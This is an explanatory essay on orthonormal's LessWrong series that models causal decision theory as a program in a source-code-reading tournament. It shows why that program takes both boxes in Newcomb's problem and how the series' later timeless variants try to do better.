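# Orthonormal's substitution model of causal decision theory and why it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem

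## Newcomb's problem as a game between programs

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent should judge an act by what it causes, holding fixed whatever it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that CDT takes the dependence of outcomes on options to be causal and not merely evidential. In April 2012 orthonormal, a pseudonymous author on the web forum LessWrong, wrote the theory as a computer program in *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part II*. The program substitutes trial values for its own output in the payoff calculation and picks the value that gives the highest payoff. An opponent that reads the program's source code still reads the real code, with no trial value in it. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a chooser and a predictor, the program takes both boxes, as causal decision theorists recommend,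 and gets the smaller prize.

Two earlier posts give the background. *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer*, of 13 March 2012, explains the subject informally. *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I*, of 24 March, sets up a contest between programs and shows how the most obvious entry goes wrong. Part II followed on 6 April, and Part III, about the rival timeless decision theory, on 14 April.

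### The two boxes

In the Primer, a decision theory is an algorithm that takes in what an agent knows and values and returns an action. Sensible-looking algorithms return different actions in Newcomb's problem. An agent X meets Omega, a very smart and honest alien who can accurately predict what X would do in various situations. Omega presents a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. X may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted X's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that X would one-box.

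| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| X takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| X takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By the time X chooses, Omega has already acted, so X's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore a dominant option, meaning that it pays more than any alternative whatever the other player does, and a causal decision theorist takes it. Omega easily foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so X gets only $1,000. In the Primer, X's cousin Z, who does not follow CDT, takes only the opaque box and finds the million inside.

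Orthonormal traces the result to an assumption of independence. A CDT agent supposes that everyone else's simultaneous decisions would stay the same whichever way it decided. This assumption describes the game poorly when the predictor is accurate, because two of the four cells in the table never occur.

The Primer defends Newcomb's problem against the objection that anyone can invent a situation that punishes good reasoners and rewards bad ones. It argues that the problem is fair because the money depends only on which action Omega foresees, whatever process led X to that action. The puzzle also doesn't need a perfect predictor. If Omega were right 90% of the time, one-boxers would average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. In episode 49 (2026) of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described a plainly unfair case in which somebody works out which decision theory you run, punches you if it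 is one particular theory and gives you $1 million if it is any other. His guest Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who studies games between programs, replied that most people would want payoffs to depend on behaviour, but he doubted that this condition is enough by itself to make a problem fair.

The same reasoning costs a CDT agent money in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. With the Primer's numbers, each player gets 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the cooperator gets 10. Defection dominates cooperation, so a CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, although it could prove that the two decisions will be identical.

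### The tournament

People misperceive and misremember, which complicates any test of a decision theory. Part I avoids these problems by using a tournament between computer programs. Each programmer submits a program to play one-on-one against the others in a series of games not announced in advance. In each round, a program X faces an opponent Y, and both can read each other's source code and the game's. Each program picks one of several options, at random if its programmer likes, and the payoffs depend only on the two programs' outputs. The programs keep no memory between rounds and cannot rewrite themselves.

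Most entrants try to win prizes for themselves, but the organisers may add test programs, such as a version of Newcomb's predictor or a program that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They may also add exact copies of X, but X's programmer does not receive the copies' winnings. There are enough prizes for everyone, so X should maximise its own average winnings rather than try to make others lose.

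Part II states this more exactly by treating the game as a third program, G. It runs X on three inputs (the code of G, the number 1 and the code of Y) and runs Y on the code of G, the number 2 and the code of X. The numbers tell each program which player it is. G then computes a payoff U for X's programmer and a payoff V for Y's. Written out in full, the first payoff is

U( X(code of G, 1, code of Y), Y(code of G, 2, code of X) ).

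X can also obtain its own code by quining, a standard trick with which a program reconstructs its own text. X appears twice in the formula, because G uses X's output and Y reads X's code. In orthonormal's scheme, CDT and timeless decision theory differ in how they handle the second appearance.

The setting predates Orthonormal's work. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives its current name as open-source game theory and credits the early work to Howard and Tennenholtz. Oesterheld dates the first proposal to about 1984 and thinks later papers reinvented it roughly three times. According to Oesterheld, all the early papers found the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. People have also held tournaments between programs, with mixed results. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalled one from around 2014 in which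 many entries just searched the opponent's text for particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a later paper on programs of this kind, treats the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. In both, one party can base its move on what it works out about the other's move.

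### What a program can deduce

A cautious entrant could have X play its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Every game in the tournament has at least one, if random strategies count. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, both players choose each move at random a third of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this approach keeps X from cooperating while Y defects. Some games have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the approach doesn't say which to choose, but orthonormal considers an arbitrary one a decent fallback.

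The equilibrium strategy is only a fallback because X can often do better by reading Y's code. If X discovers from the code that Y always throws rock, X should throw paper every time, but the equilibrium strategy would ignore this information.

Orthonormal therefore gives every program an inference module, a component that tries to prove statements about programs' code. For each statement, the module returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and a valid module never proves a false statement. One example is an automated theorem prover that stops after a set time. The module must sometimes return "unknown" because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem both imply that no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. For example, a program could apply the module to its own code and then do the opposite of what the module predicts. Any prediction would be wrong,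 so a valid module must not make one. A similar problem can arise in the game when X tries to deduce Y's output while Y is trying to deduce X's.

### Naive Decision Theory

With these parts in hand, the obvious program is the one that orthonormal names Naive Decision Theory:

1. For each option, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs this option, the payoff is u".
2. If that succeeds for every option, output the one with the largest u.
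3. If it fails for some option, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The worst case looks like the equilibrium payoff, which would be tolerable. In fact the program can do much worse, and it needs no opponent to do so. Part I's example is a one-player game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b. The intended run is short:

1. X proves "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
2. X proves "if X outputs b, the payoff is $10".
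3. X outputs b.

But another run is just as consistent:

1. X proves "X outputs a".
2. X proves "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
3. X proves "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
4. X outputs a.

The third line is true, although it looks like an error about the game. In the logic that theorem provers use, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. X does not output b, so "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0" is true, and it would still be true with $1 million in place of $0. X compares $1 with $0 and takes the dollar, which makes the first line true as well, and no valid module has proved anything false.

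Orthonormal calls the third line a spurious counterfactual, meaning a statement of the form "if X does this, the payoff is u" that is true only because X does not do it. X can prove such statements only about options it does not take. For the option X takes, the "if" part is true, so a false payoff would make the whole statement false.

So far this shows only that the bad run contains no contradiction, not how X could prove its first line. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives that line for a game that pays 5 or 10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, another proposed successor to CDT.) With orthonormal's amounts, the argument is as follows. Suppose a proof exists that X outputs a. Then a proof exists that X does not output b, and hence a proof of "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0". If X's search reaches that proof before the genuine one about $10, X compares $1 with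 $0 and outputs a. So with this search order, if "X outputs a" is provable, it is true, and X's own proof system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, whenever such a system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. The system therefore proves that X outputs a, without needing the initial supposition.

The argument works only if X can prove that it would find the spurious proof first. Benson-Tilsen points out that without this condition, the same steps would also prove that X takes the larger sum, and the system would contradict itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that a program that tries short proofs first will take the larger sum in such a simple game, because the genuine proofs are very short. They worry that this protection disappears as games get harder. If the game is replaced with an equivalent one that takes a long calculation to evaluate,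 the genuine proof gets longer, but the spurious one hardly does because it bypasses the calculation.

### Repairs that fail

Part I explains that forbidding X to derive "X outputs a" as a step would not prevent spurious counterfactuals, because self-reference can be indirect. Gödel numbering encodes programs and proofs as numbers, so a statement that seems to concern only arithmetic can amount to a statement about X's own inference module. X might derive a few such statements, and the spurious counterfactuals would follow from them without X ever explicitly deducing anything about itself. A filter would have to recognise every possible encoding of the module, which orthonormal notes is provably impossible.

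X also cannot count on finding the genuine proofs first. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) constructed a valid but malicious proof searcher for a game in which one action pays 5 and the other pays 10. The searcher ignores every proof except one showing that the action worth 5 is best. By Löb's theorem that proof exists, and an agent that acts on it takes the 5. A commenter on the post, gRR, then used a non-malicious searcher and made the game malicious instead. gRR's game first looks for a proof that the agent will take action 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and nothing for anything else; if not, it pays 10 for action 2. The agent takes action 1. This game stretches the tournament's rule that payoffs depend only on outputs a little, because an agent that took action 1 without a findable proof that it would do so would get nothing. Still,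 the two constructions bear out a fear orthonormal first offered as speculation, that a rival who knew X's code in advance might steer its deductions.

In a third repair, X proves statements about its opponent Y, of the form "if X outputs a, Y outputs c", and then looks up the payoffs. Orthonormal could not see how to exploit this version in a straightforward Prisoner's Dilemma. But X would have to assume the payoff table is correct, since it could not safely deduce the table from the game's code. Spurious statements about Y could also still lead X to two-box or to defect against its own copy.

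Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that works for simple agents, in which an agent that proves it will not take some action should immediately take it. A sound agent then never finds such a proof, so the spurious counterfactuals that depend on one do not arise. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for one class of simple proof-searching agents, only a strategy of this kind guarantees the best action. He found it unsatisfying because the agent seems to undermine its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

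The Primer set five conditions for a theory better than CDT. Programmers should be able to formalise it at least as well as CDT. Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's, which means the right answer in every one-player game and at least the equilibrium payoff in zero-sum games against a capable opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should achieve mutual cooperation with some agents where CDT gets mutual defection, never cooperate with a defector, and arguably defect against a partner who would cooperate regardless. It should one-box in Newcomb's problem. Finally, it should be reasonably simple, without many special rules. Naive Decision Theory fails the second condition because it can take $1 over $10 in a one-player game. Part II fixes this by having X substitute trial values for its output, so that the payoffs it compares no longer depend on what X will actually do.

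## How substitution turns a program into a causal decision maker

Naive Decision Theory fails because X reasons about its own output while trying to choose it. Part II therefore starts from the principle that X should base its output only on deductions about statements that are in some sense independent of that output. Orthonormal first applies this principle to reading a game's payoffs from its code, which Naive Decision Theory could not do reliably.

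### Reading the payoff table

To find the payoff from the game program G when X outputs a and Y outputs L, X takes G's code, substitutes a where G would use X's output and L where G would use Y's, and computes the result. Doing this for every pair of outputs fills in the whole payoff table.

In Part I's one-player game, G pays $1 if X outputs a and $10 if X outputs b. Substituting b for X's output turns G's rule into "pay $1 if b is a, pay $10 if b is b", which gives $10. The result is $10 even if X will actually output a, because X's actual output no longer appears in the calculation. The spurious counterfactual "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0" depended on X's actual output. "U(b) = 10" is unconditional arithmetic, so nothing X does can make "U(b) = 0" true as well.

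In the comments on Part II, orthonormal quoted a comparison with a pocket calculator. A calculator that works out 2 + 3 gets 5. If it instead worked out what it would itself display for 2 + 3, any answer would be self-consistent. For example, displaying 42 would make 42 correct.

Substituting b for X's output also differs from assuming that X outputs b. A commenter on Part I of *Decision Theories* explained that the difference is the direction of replacement. An assumption gives the theorem prover the equation "X's output = b", which it can use in both directions. If X actually outputs a, the prover can combine this equation with facts about X's code to derive a contradiction, and from that it can prove anything. Substitution works in only one direction, because it replaces X's output with b at the start and gives the prover no equation for reversing the replacement.

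The method relies on the tournament's rule that payoffs depend only on the two programs' outputs. gRR's malicious game stretches that rule, and no single payoff table describes it.

Substitution also fills a gap in Part I. X needs a correct payoff table even to find a Nash equilibrium, and orthonormal admits in a note to Part II that Part I assumed X was given one. When a reader of *Decision Theories* suggested that X could read the table from the game's code, orthonormal replied that reading it correctly is "tantamount to what you do to implement CDT".

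### The program

Once it has the table, X still has to predict Y. The following steps are a reconstruction from orthonormal's commentary on the program:

1. Substitute each pair of outputs into G's code and record the payoffs.
2. Try to deduce the actual output of Y, which runs on the code of G, the number 2 and the code of X.
3. If the deduction succeeds, output the option that pays X the most against that output.
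4. If it fails, play a default Nash equilibrium strategy.

Predicting Y's move can also shift X from one equilibrium to another. Suppose two drivers, X and Y, must pick the same side of the road, and X drives on the left by default. If X deduces from Y's code that Y always drives on the right, X drives on the right too.

The model needs only small additions to handle random strategies. If X deduces that Y picks its option at random with certain probabilities, X compares the average payoffs of its own options against that mixture. If the default equilibrium is random, orthonormal adds it to the table as one more option for each player, with the average payoffs filled in.

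### The two places where X appears

Step 3 contains the second use of substitution. For each option x, the program evaluates

U( x, Y(code of G, 2, code of X) ).

This is the formula for X's payoff with only one of the two occurrences of X replaced.

| Where X appears | In the real round | In X's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| G uses X's output to compute the payoff | X(code of G, 1, code of Y) | the trial value x |
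| Y reads X's source code | code of X | code of X, unchanged |

Y therefore gives the same output, y, in every line of the calculation. X compares U(a, y) with U(b, y), and both numbers come from the payoff table.

Substitution prevents the failure that made Naive Decision Theory take $1 over $10. If X's inference module again proves that X outputs a, the proof may help X work out what Y does, since Y might be reasoning about X. But the proof cannot change the table's entries, and X's comparison doesn't use statements of the form "if X outputs b", which the proof would make vacuously true.

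Some circularity remains, as orthonormal acknowledges, because Y may base its output on X's code. Two copies of the program choosing a side of the road might each deduce that the other will drive on the left, or that the other will drive on the right, and either outcome is consistent. Unlike the naive program, X relies on a prediction that must be true. If X validly deduces that Y drives on the left, Y does, and X's reply is the best available. A self-fulfilling deduction could still lead the two programs to the worse of two equilibria, but it could not make X take $1 when $10 was on offer.

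In orthonormal's philosophical reading of this calculation, X takes into account that Y is trying to infer X's output, but treats Y as if it were studying an unrelated program. Y's conclusion about that program goes into the prediction y, which doesn't change when X tries different values of x. Orthonormal calls X an instance of causal decision theory because it acts as if its own eventual output cannot cause Y's output.

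The assumption correctly describes cause and effect within a round. G runs the two programs separately, and neither receives the other's output. Y does receive X's code, but X cannot rewrite its code during the round, so a causal decision theorist would treat that code as fixed.

### What orthonormal claims for it

Part II claims that the program plays optimally in "one-player games", meaning games where Y's output doesn't depend on X's code and X's inference module can deduce that output. This follows from steps 2 and 3. But even if Y always gives the same output, its calculation may be too long for X's module to follow. X then falls back on its default strategy and may earn less than it could have.

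The post makes the same claim for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees X a certain average payoff whatever Y does. If X can predict Y, it plays its best reply, which earns at least as much as the equilibrium strategy would have. If X cannot predict Y, it plays the equilibrium strategy. Either way, X's average payoff is at least the guaranteed amount.

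If X has a dominant option, the program always takes it. That option is the best reply to anything Y might do, and X also plays it in every equilibrium, so steps 3 and 4 agree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program defects whether or not it can predict its opponent.

The most ambitious claim is that X is "un-exploitable". Take the Nash equilibrium that pays X the least, and call its two moves x\* and y\*. Orthonormal's claim is that every round ends with

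U(X, Y) ≥ U(x\*, y\*) or V(X, Y) ≤ V(x\*, y\*).

Y cannot push X below X's worst equilibrium payoff and also earn more than Y would have earned at that equilibrium. Orthonormal takes this to mean that if Y is trying to maximise its own payoff, X should get at least X's worst equilibrium payoff.

### A game that breaks the last guarantee

This claim is false as stated. The following game, which is not from the post, is a counterexample. Each cell gives X's payoff, then Y's.

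| | Y plays L | Y plays R |
|---|---|---|
| X plays a | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| X plays b | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Y gets a higher payoff from R than from L whichever option X takes, so Y plays R in any equilibrium. X's best reply to R is b, so the only equilibrium is (b, R), where X gets 5 and Y gets 2.

Now let Y be a one-line program that always outputs L. X reads the code, deduces that Y outputs L, and compares its own payoffs of 1 for a and 0 for b, so it outputs a. X gets 1 instead of 5 and Y gets 3 instead of 2, so both halves of the guarantee fail.

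X makes no mistake within the round, because a is the better reply to an opponent that is certain to play L. Y's programmer gains by committing to a move that would be a bad choice if X could not predict it, an advantage that game theorists call Stackelberg leadership. This works only because X reads Y's code and adapts. If X had ignored the code and played its equilibrium strategy b, Y would have got 1 for playing L instead of the 2 it could have got for playing R.

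A Y that always plays L can still be trying to maximise its payoff, even though R gives it more in either row. The tournament's entrants submit programs, and against X a program that always plays L gets 3, while one that always plays R gets 2. L would be a mistake if Y's side were choosing a move with X's move held fixed.

The gloss holds on the narrower reading, at least when X predicts Y. X's output is then the best reply to Y's. If Y's output is also the best reply to what X actually outputs, neither player could gain by changing its move alone. The two outputs therefore form a Nash equilibrium, so X gets at least as much as it would in its worst Nash equilibrium. In the counterexample, Y's output is not a best reply, since Y would earn 4 by playing R against a.

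Orthonormal excludes some opponents, but not the program that always plays L. A commenter on *Decision Theories* had objected that no decision theory could be correct against every population, because opponents could defect against whoever used it and cooperate with everyone else. Orthonormal replied that an agent trying to maximise its stated payoffs would not behave like that, and that an opponent that did would not be playing a constant strategy either. The program that always plays L is a constant strategy that never looks at X's code, and its programmer earns more by submitting it.

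Even where the guarantee holds, it can be very weak. In a bargaining game discussed on LessWrong, two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. If Y is a program that always asks for 9, X can get at most $1, so X asks for 1. This does not violate the guarantee, because the game also has an equilibrium in which X asks for 0 and Y asks for 10. X's worst equilibrium payoff is therefore zero, so any result would satisfy the first half of the condition.

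### Holding out for the default payoff

A note to Part II describes a variant of the program that removes Y's gain in the counterexample. The variant plays its best reply only if that reply has a higher payoff than X's default equilibrium. Otherwise it plays its part of the default equilibrium.

In the counterexample, the default is worth 5 to X. The best reply to a Y that always plays L is worth only 1, so the variant outputs b instead.

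| | Y always plays L | Y always plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | X gets 1, Y gets 3 | X gets 5, Y gets 2 |
| Variant | X gets 0, Y gets 1 | X gets 5, Y gets 2 |

A programmer who expects to meet the variant does better by submitting R. More generally, Y can get more than its default equilibrium payoff against the variant only if X also gets more than its own. X departs from the default only when it gets a higher payoff by doing so. If X plays the default, Y can't do better than its equilibrium payoff, because Y's equilibrium strategy is by definition a best reply to X's.

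However, X gets 0 instead of 1 from any opponent that always plays L. The tournament may well include such opponents among the organisers' test programs, since the organisers have no reason to make those programs respond to a threat. The variant therefore no longer has the guarantee for one-player games, so it fails the Primer's second condition for a better theory.

Which version earns more in this game depends on the other entrants. Suppose a share p of opponents always play L, and the rest submit whichever of the two constant programs earns them more against the version of X they expect. The original program then earns 1 in every round. The variant earns 0 against the opponents who always play L and 5 against the rest, an average of 5(1 − p), so it earns more than the original if p is below 80%.

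Orthonormal illustrates this with a game that has more than one equilibrium. If X's default is an equilibrium where it gets 2, the variant won't accept one where it gets 1, though the original program often would have. Against an opponent that always picks the second column, the variant gets nothing. Two such programs that each play for a different equilibrium would reach neither. Orthonormal describes this as a trade-off and adds that other algorithms can in many cases get the benefits of both approaches.

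## Running the program against the predictor

A note at the end of Part II turns Newcomb's problem into a round of the tournament, in which X plays a game, N, against a predictor program, P. X outputs 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both boxes. P outputs 1 to fill the opaque box and 2 to leave it empty.

Part III gives two of X's payoffs, 100 if P foresees one-boxing and 1 if P foresees two-boxing. The values 0 and 101 in the other two cells below are illustrative, chosen so that the visible box always adds 1. *Decision Theories* suggests also rewarding P whenever its output matches X's choice, and the table sets that reward at 1. Each cell gives X's payoff, then P's.

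| | P outputs 1 (box full) | P outputs 2 (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs 1 (one-boxes) | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |
| X outputs 2 (two-boxes) | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

P tries to deduce what X will output against it. If P proves that X outputs 1, P outputs 1. Otherwise, including when it can prove nothing about X, P outputs 2.

### Two branches with the same result

X first reads the payoff table from N's code. It then tries to deduce P's actual output, leaving its own source code unchanged where P reads it.

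If X deduces P's output, it outputs 2 in either case. When P outputs 1, X compares 100 for one-boxing with 101 for two-boxing, and when P outputs 2, it compares 0 with 1.

If the deduction fails, X plays its default Nash equilibrium strategy. X earns more by outputting 2, whatever P outputs, so X must output 2 in any equilibrium, and P's best reply is also 2. This is the game's only equilibrium, so X takes both boxes in this branch too.

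P can prove that X outputs 2 by showing that X's inference module eventually returns an answer and that every possible answer leads to that output. The proof doesn't depend on how powerful the module is or which branch X will follow. P then leaves the box empty, and X gets 1.

X never compares 100 with 101. P outputs 1 only after proving that X outputs 1, and a valid module cannot prove that about a program that outputs 2. So P never fills the box for this X, and X can never validly deduce that the box is full. By the same reasoning, no program that faces a valid P can receive 101.

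A weaker predictor wouldn't help X. P fills the box only if it proves that X one-boxes, so a P that could prove nothing about X would also leave the box empty.

X may also have trouble deducing P's output, even though it looks obvious. To prove that P outputs 2, X has to show that P's search never finds a proof that X one-boxes. X could go through P's whole search, but that takes more computing time than P has. X could instead try to prove that P's module never proves anything false. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, so X cannot prove this if it uses the same axioms as P. Orthonormal later ran into the same problem with a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Proving that this program defects against an opponent that always defects required a stronger proof system than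 the basic one.

This doesn't change what the CDT program does, because both branches end in two-boxing. Other agents can lose by being able to predict the predictor. The Alignment Forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent. If the agent works out the predictor's output first and then treats it as settled, it seems to gain money by also taking the visible box. A predictor that foresees this reasoning leaves the opaque box empty.

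### Proving and running

P could also predict X by running X's code and seeing what it outputs. A commenter on Part I suggested that entrants do this to their opponents. Orthonormal replied that a program facing its own copy would then simulate itself simulating itself, without end. X and P would have the same problem if each ran the other. X would start P, which would start X, and so on, and neither would produce an output.

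A time limit would stop the loop without changing the result. X would run out of time, fall back on its default strategy and output 2. P would run out of time before establishing that X one-boxes, so it would also output 2.

P and X don't loop if only one of them runs the other. P can run an X that reasons by proof, wait for X's inference module to stop, and read off the 2.

Orthonormal's main answer to the commenter was that a program can often prove things about another program without running it, as the commenter's own example shows. If each program has ten seconds to calculate, an opponent could make its code take exactly ten seconds to run, which would leave no time for anything else. But anyone who reads a program that rolls dice for 9.99 seconds and then picks rock can see that it picks rock. P's proof about X similarly covers both branches without running X's search.

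Whichever method P uses, X makes the same choice. Let q be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing yields 100q on average and two-boxing yields 100q + 1. X holds q fixed when it compares them, so two-boxing always comes out ahead by 1. Two-boxing would be right against a program that filled the box for everyone, because X would get 101 and a one-boxer only 100.

Random strategies raise a further possibility. A reader of Part III had supposed that one could beat the predictor by one-boxing 51% of the time, if it simply went by the more likely choice. In N, that would pay an average of 0.51 × 100 + 0.49 × 101, or 100.49. Orthonormal prefers a predictor that estimates the chance p that the agent will one-box and puts p times $1 million in the box. In N's units, an accurate predictor of this kind would put in 100p, and the agent would average

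100p + (1 − p) = 1 + 99p.

The expected payoff is highest when p is 1, so the agent does best by always one-boxing. The CDT program treats the 100p as fixed, so it takes both boxes and gets 1.

According to the note that introduces N, a programmer who expects to meet P has every incentive to make it easy to deduce that X one-boxes. But when X is the CDT program, P has a simple proof that X two-boxes.

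### Substituting inside the predictor

One remedy would be to add a special rule to CDT. Part II describes a program that follows CDT except in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it cooperates if it can establish that its opponent's code is equivalent to its own. Orthonormal notes that another rule could make the program one-box in games like N. The patched program would meet the first four of the Primer's conditions for a better theory but not the fifth, simplicity. Such patches also don't help with harder problems, such as games with three players.

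A commenter on Part II proposed a more general method, in which X would also substitute its trial value inside the opponent, wherever the opponent's calculation depends on X's code. The table compares the two calculations in N, where y is the output of P that the CDT program holds fixed.

| Trial value | Substituting only in the payoff calculation | Substituting inside P as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-box) | U(1, y), which is 100 or 0 | U(1, 1) = 100 |
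| 2 (two-box) | U(2, y), which is 101 or 1 | U(2, 2) = 1 |

In the right-hand column, P's output changes with the trial value, so X compares 100 with 1 and takes only the opaque box. The commenter added that this also avoids the naive program's problem.

Another comment compared the method to finding the best angle at which to throw a stone. The thrower writes the distance as a function of the angle and solves for the angle that gives the longest throw. In Newcomb's problem, the unknown is the choice, and it appears twice in the payoff formula.

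The comparison is imperfect because the stone's flight depends on the angle itself, while P doesn't receive X's output. P reads the text of a program and tries to prove things about it. The trial value 1 is a number with no text to analyse, so X has to choose a program that outputs 1 and work out how P would respond to that program. The choice matters because P might be able to analyse one such program and not another.

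Part II ends here, warning that the most obvious choice has two major flaws. The first commenter wondered what could be so wrong with a method engineers use all the time, for example in a program that aims a gun. Orthonormal replied that the flaws wouldn't matter in most settings. They appear when a program's output might depend on its own output.

### Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory

The obvious choice is the simplest program that gives the output in question. In N these are A1, which always one-boxes, and A2, which always two-boxes. Part III builds a program on this idea, which in outline works as follows:

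1. For each option i, deduce what the opponent would output against Ai, the program that always outputs i.
2. Work out the payoff for Ai in that round.
3. Output the option whose constant program gets the highest payoff.

Orthonormal calls this "Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory". It is a first attempt to formalise timeless decision theory, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented.

Against P, the program X deduces that P would fill the box for A1 and leave it empty for A2. Both deductions are easy because A1 and A2 are simple. A1 would get 100 and A2 would get 1, so X copies A1 and one-boxes. If P can follow this reasoning, it proves that X one-boxes, so it fills the box and X gets 100.

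Spurious counterfactuals cannot arise here, because "P outputs 1 against A1" is a statement about two programs other than X, and its truth doesn't depend on what X does.

The first flaw appears when P is powerful enough to analyse A1 and A2 but not X. Proving that A1 outputs 1 takes almost no work, but to prove that X outputs 1, P has to prove what X will deduce about P's behaviour towards A1 and A2. If P can't prove this, it leaves the box empty. X has already concluded that one-boxing pays 100, so it takes the empty box and gets 0, whereas the CDT program would have got 1.

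The other flaw shows up when two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program defects against any opponent whose move is constant, so X deduces that its copy would defect against both a constant cooperator and a constant defector. With the Primer's payoffs, cooperation appears to yield 10 and defection 30, so X defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 30 instead of the 50 they would get from mutual cooperation. The constant programs are poor stand-ins for X in this game because neither gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

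### The sanity check

The first flaw comes from assuming that the opponent will respond to X as it responds to the program X is copying. Orthonormal fixes this by adding a "sanity check". Before copying the best constant program, X tries to prove that the opponent's actual output against X will give X at least the expected payoff. If it can't, X plays its default equilibrium strategy.

If P is too weak to analyse X, the check fails because P will not fill the box and X cannot prove that it will. X then defaults to two-boxing and gets 1 instead of 0.

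The check also keeps opponents from exploiting X. Suppose X's opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with the constant cooperator. Without the check, X would deduce that cooperation yields 50 and defection 30, so it would cooperate and get 10 while its opponent got 70. With the check, X cannot prove that this opponent will cooperate with it, so it defects.

Against a strong P, X one-boxes and P fills the box, although the check seems to create a deadlock. X one-boxes only if it can prove that P will fill the box, and P fills the box only if it can prove that X will one-box. Löb's theorem, which could lead Naive Decision Theory to take $1 over $10, helps X here. Let S be the statement "X one-boxes and P fills the box", and suppose S has a proof. P can then prove that X one-boxes, so it fills the box. X can prove that P fills the box, so it one-boxes, and S is true. The proof system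 can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then S", and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

Part III uses an argument of this form for two copies of its final program, which orthonormal calls "a useful kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". A footnote credited to Vladimir Nesov adds that each program must find the proof before its search stops. One solution is to calculate how long the shortest proof can be and let the programs search at least that far. A program with no search limit wouldn't need this calculation, but it would get stuck in many other rounds.

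Orthonormal claims that the program with the sanity check is un-exploitable in the same sense as the CDT program, but the earlier counterexample to that guarantee applies here too. Against an opponent that always plays L, the best constant program plays a. X's sanity check succeeds because L is the opponent's output, so the round ends as it did for the CDT program.

The check doesn't fix the second flaw, so two copies still defect against each other. Part III's full version of timeless decision theory therefore tests constant programs and also programs that try to predict the opponent's move and respond by a fixed rule. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the predicted move, or do the opposite. The program that matches the predicted move behaves like Newcomb's predictor, so an opponent does better by cooperating with it. Two copies of the full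 program each calculate that matching gets the best result, and they cooperate if the sanity check succeeds.

Orthonormal later added a warning to Part III that its main result was flawed as written. The full program sometimes had to wait for a test program's search to run out before it could determine what the test program would do, and the test program then couldn't determine what the full program would do. A reworked version called Masquerade avoids this problem by having both sides search for proofs in a series of increasingly strong systems. Orthonormal gave a new proof that two copies of Masquerade cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

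## Whether this is a fair model of causal decision theory

In N, orthonormal's CDT program gets 1 and a program that always one-boxes gets 100. This counts against CDT only if the program reasons as a causal decision theorist would, and some readers of the posts thought it didn't.

### Choosing an act and choosing a program

A commenter on Part III asked how X could sensibly treat its output as separate from everything else when its opponent has X's source code. The commenter thought the real decision in the tournament is what code to write, and sketched a causal diagram in which the three decisions are the code of X, Y and G. Together with the inference module, these determine the two outputs, and the outputs determine the payoffs. Changing X's code may therefore change both outputs. CDT counts everything a decision causes, so it would count Y's response to the code.

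Orthonormal replied that treating the output as separate "is what CDT is", whether or not that is sensible. CDT avoids harmful self-reference by trying out different values for its decision while changing nothing else in the causal graph, including copies of its own source code. A CDT agent can therefore consider how its decision will affect anyone who sees the results, but not how the decision relates to someone who predicted it.

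The two of them are describing different choices.

| | What can vary | What stays fixed | Best choice in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer, before the round | X's code | P's code and N's code | A program that P can easily prove will one-box, for 100 instead of 1 |
| The program, during the round | X's output | X's code and P's output | Both boxes, for 1 more than one box |

The programmer's choice causally affects P, since P reads the code after the programmer submits it. Orthonormal's advice in Part II, to make one-boxing easy to deduce, relies on this. A causal decision theorist who entered the tournament would follow that advice and submit a one-boxer instead of the CDT program.

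The causal choice during the round is still to take both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that people who know in advance that they will face Newcomb's problem should commit themselves to one-boxing if they can. But Schwarz describes such a commitment as turning the future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. The program that always outputs 1 is such an automaton, because it never compares payoffs.

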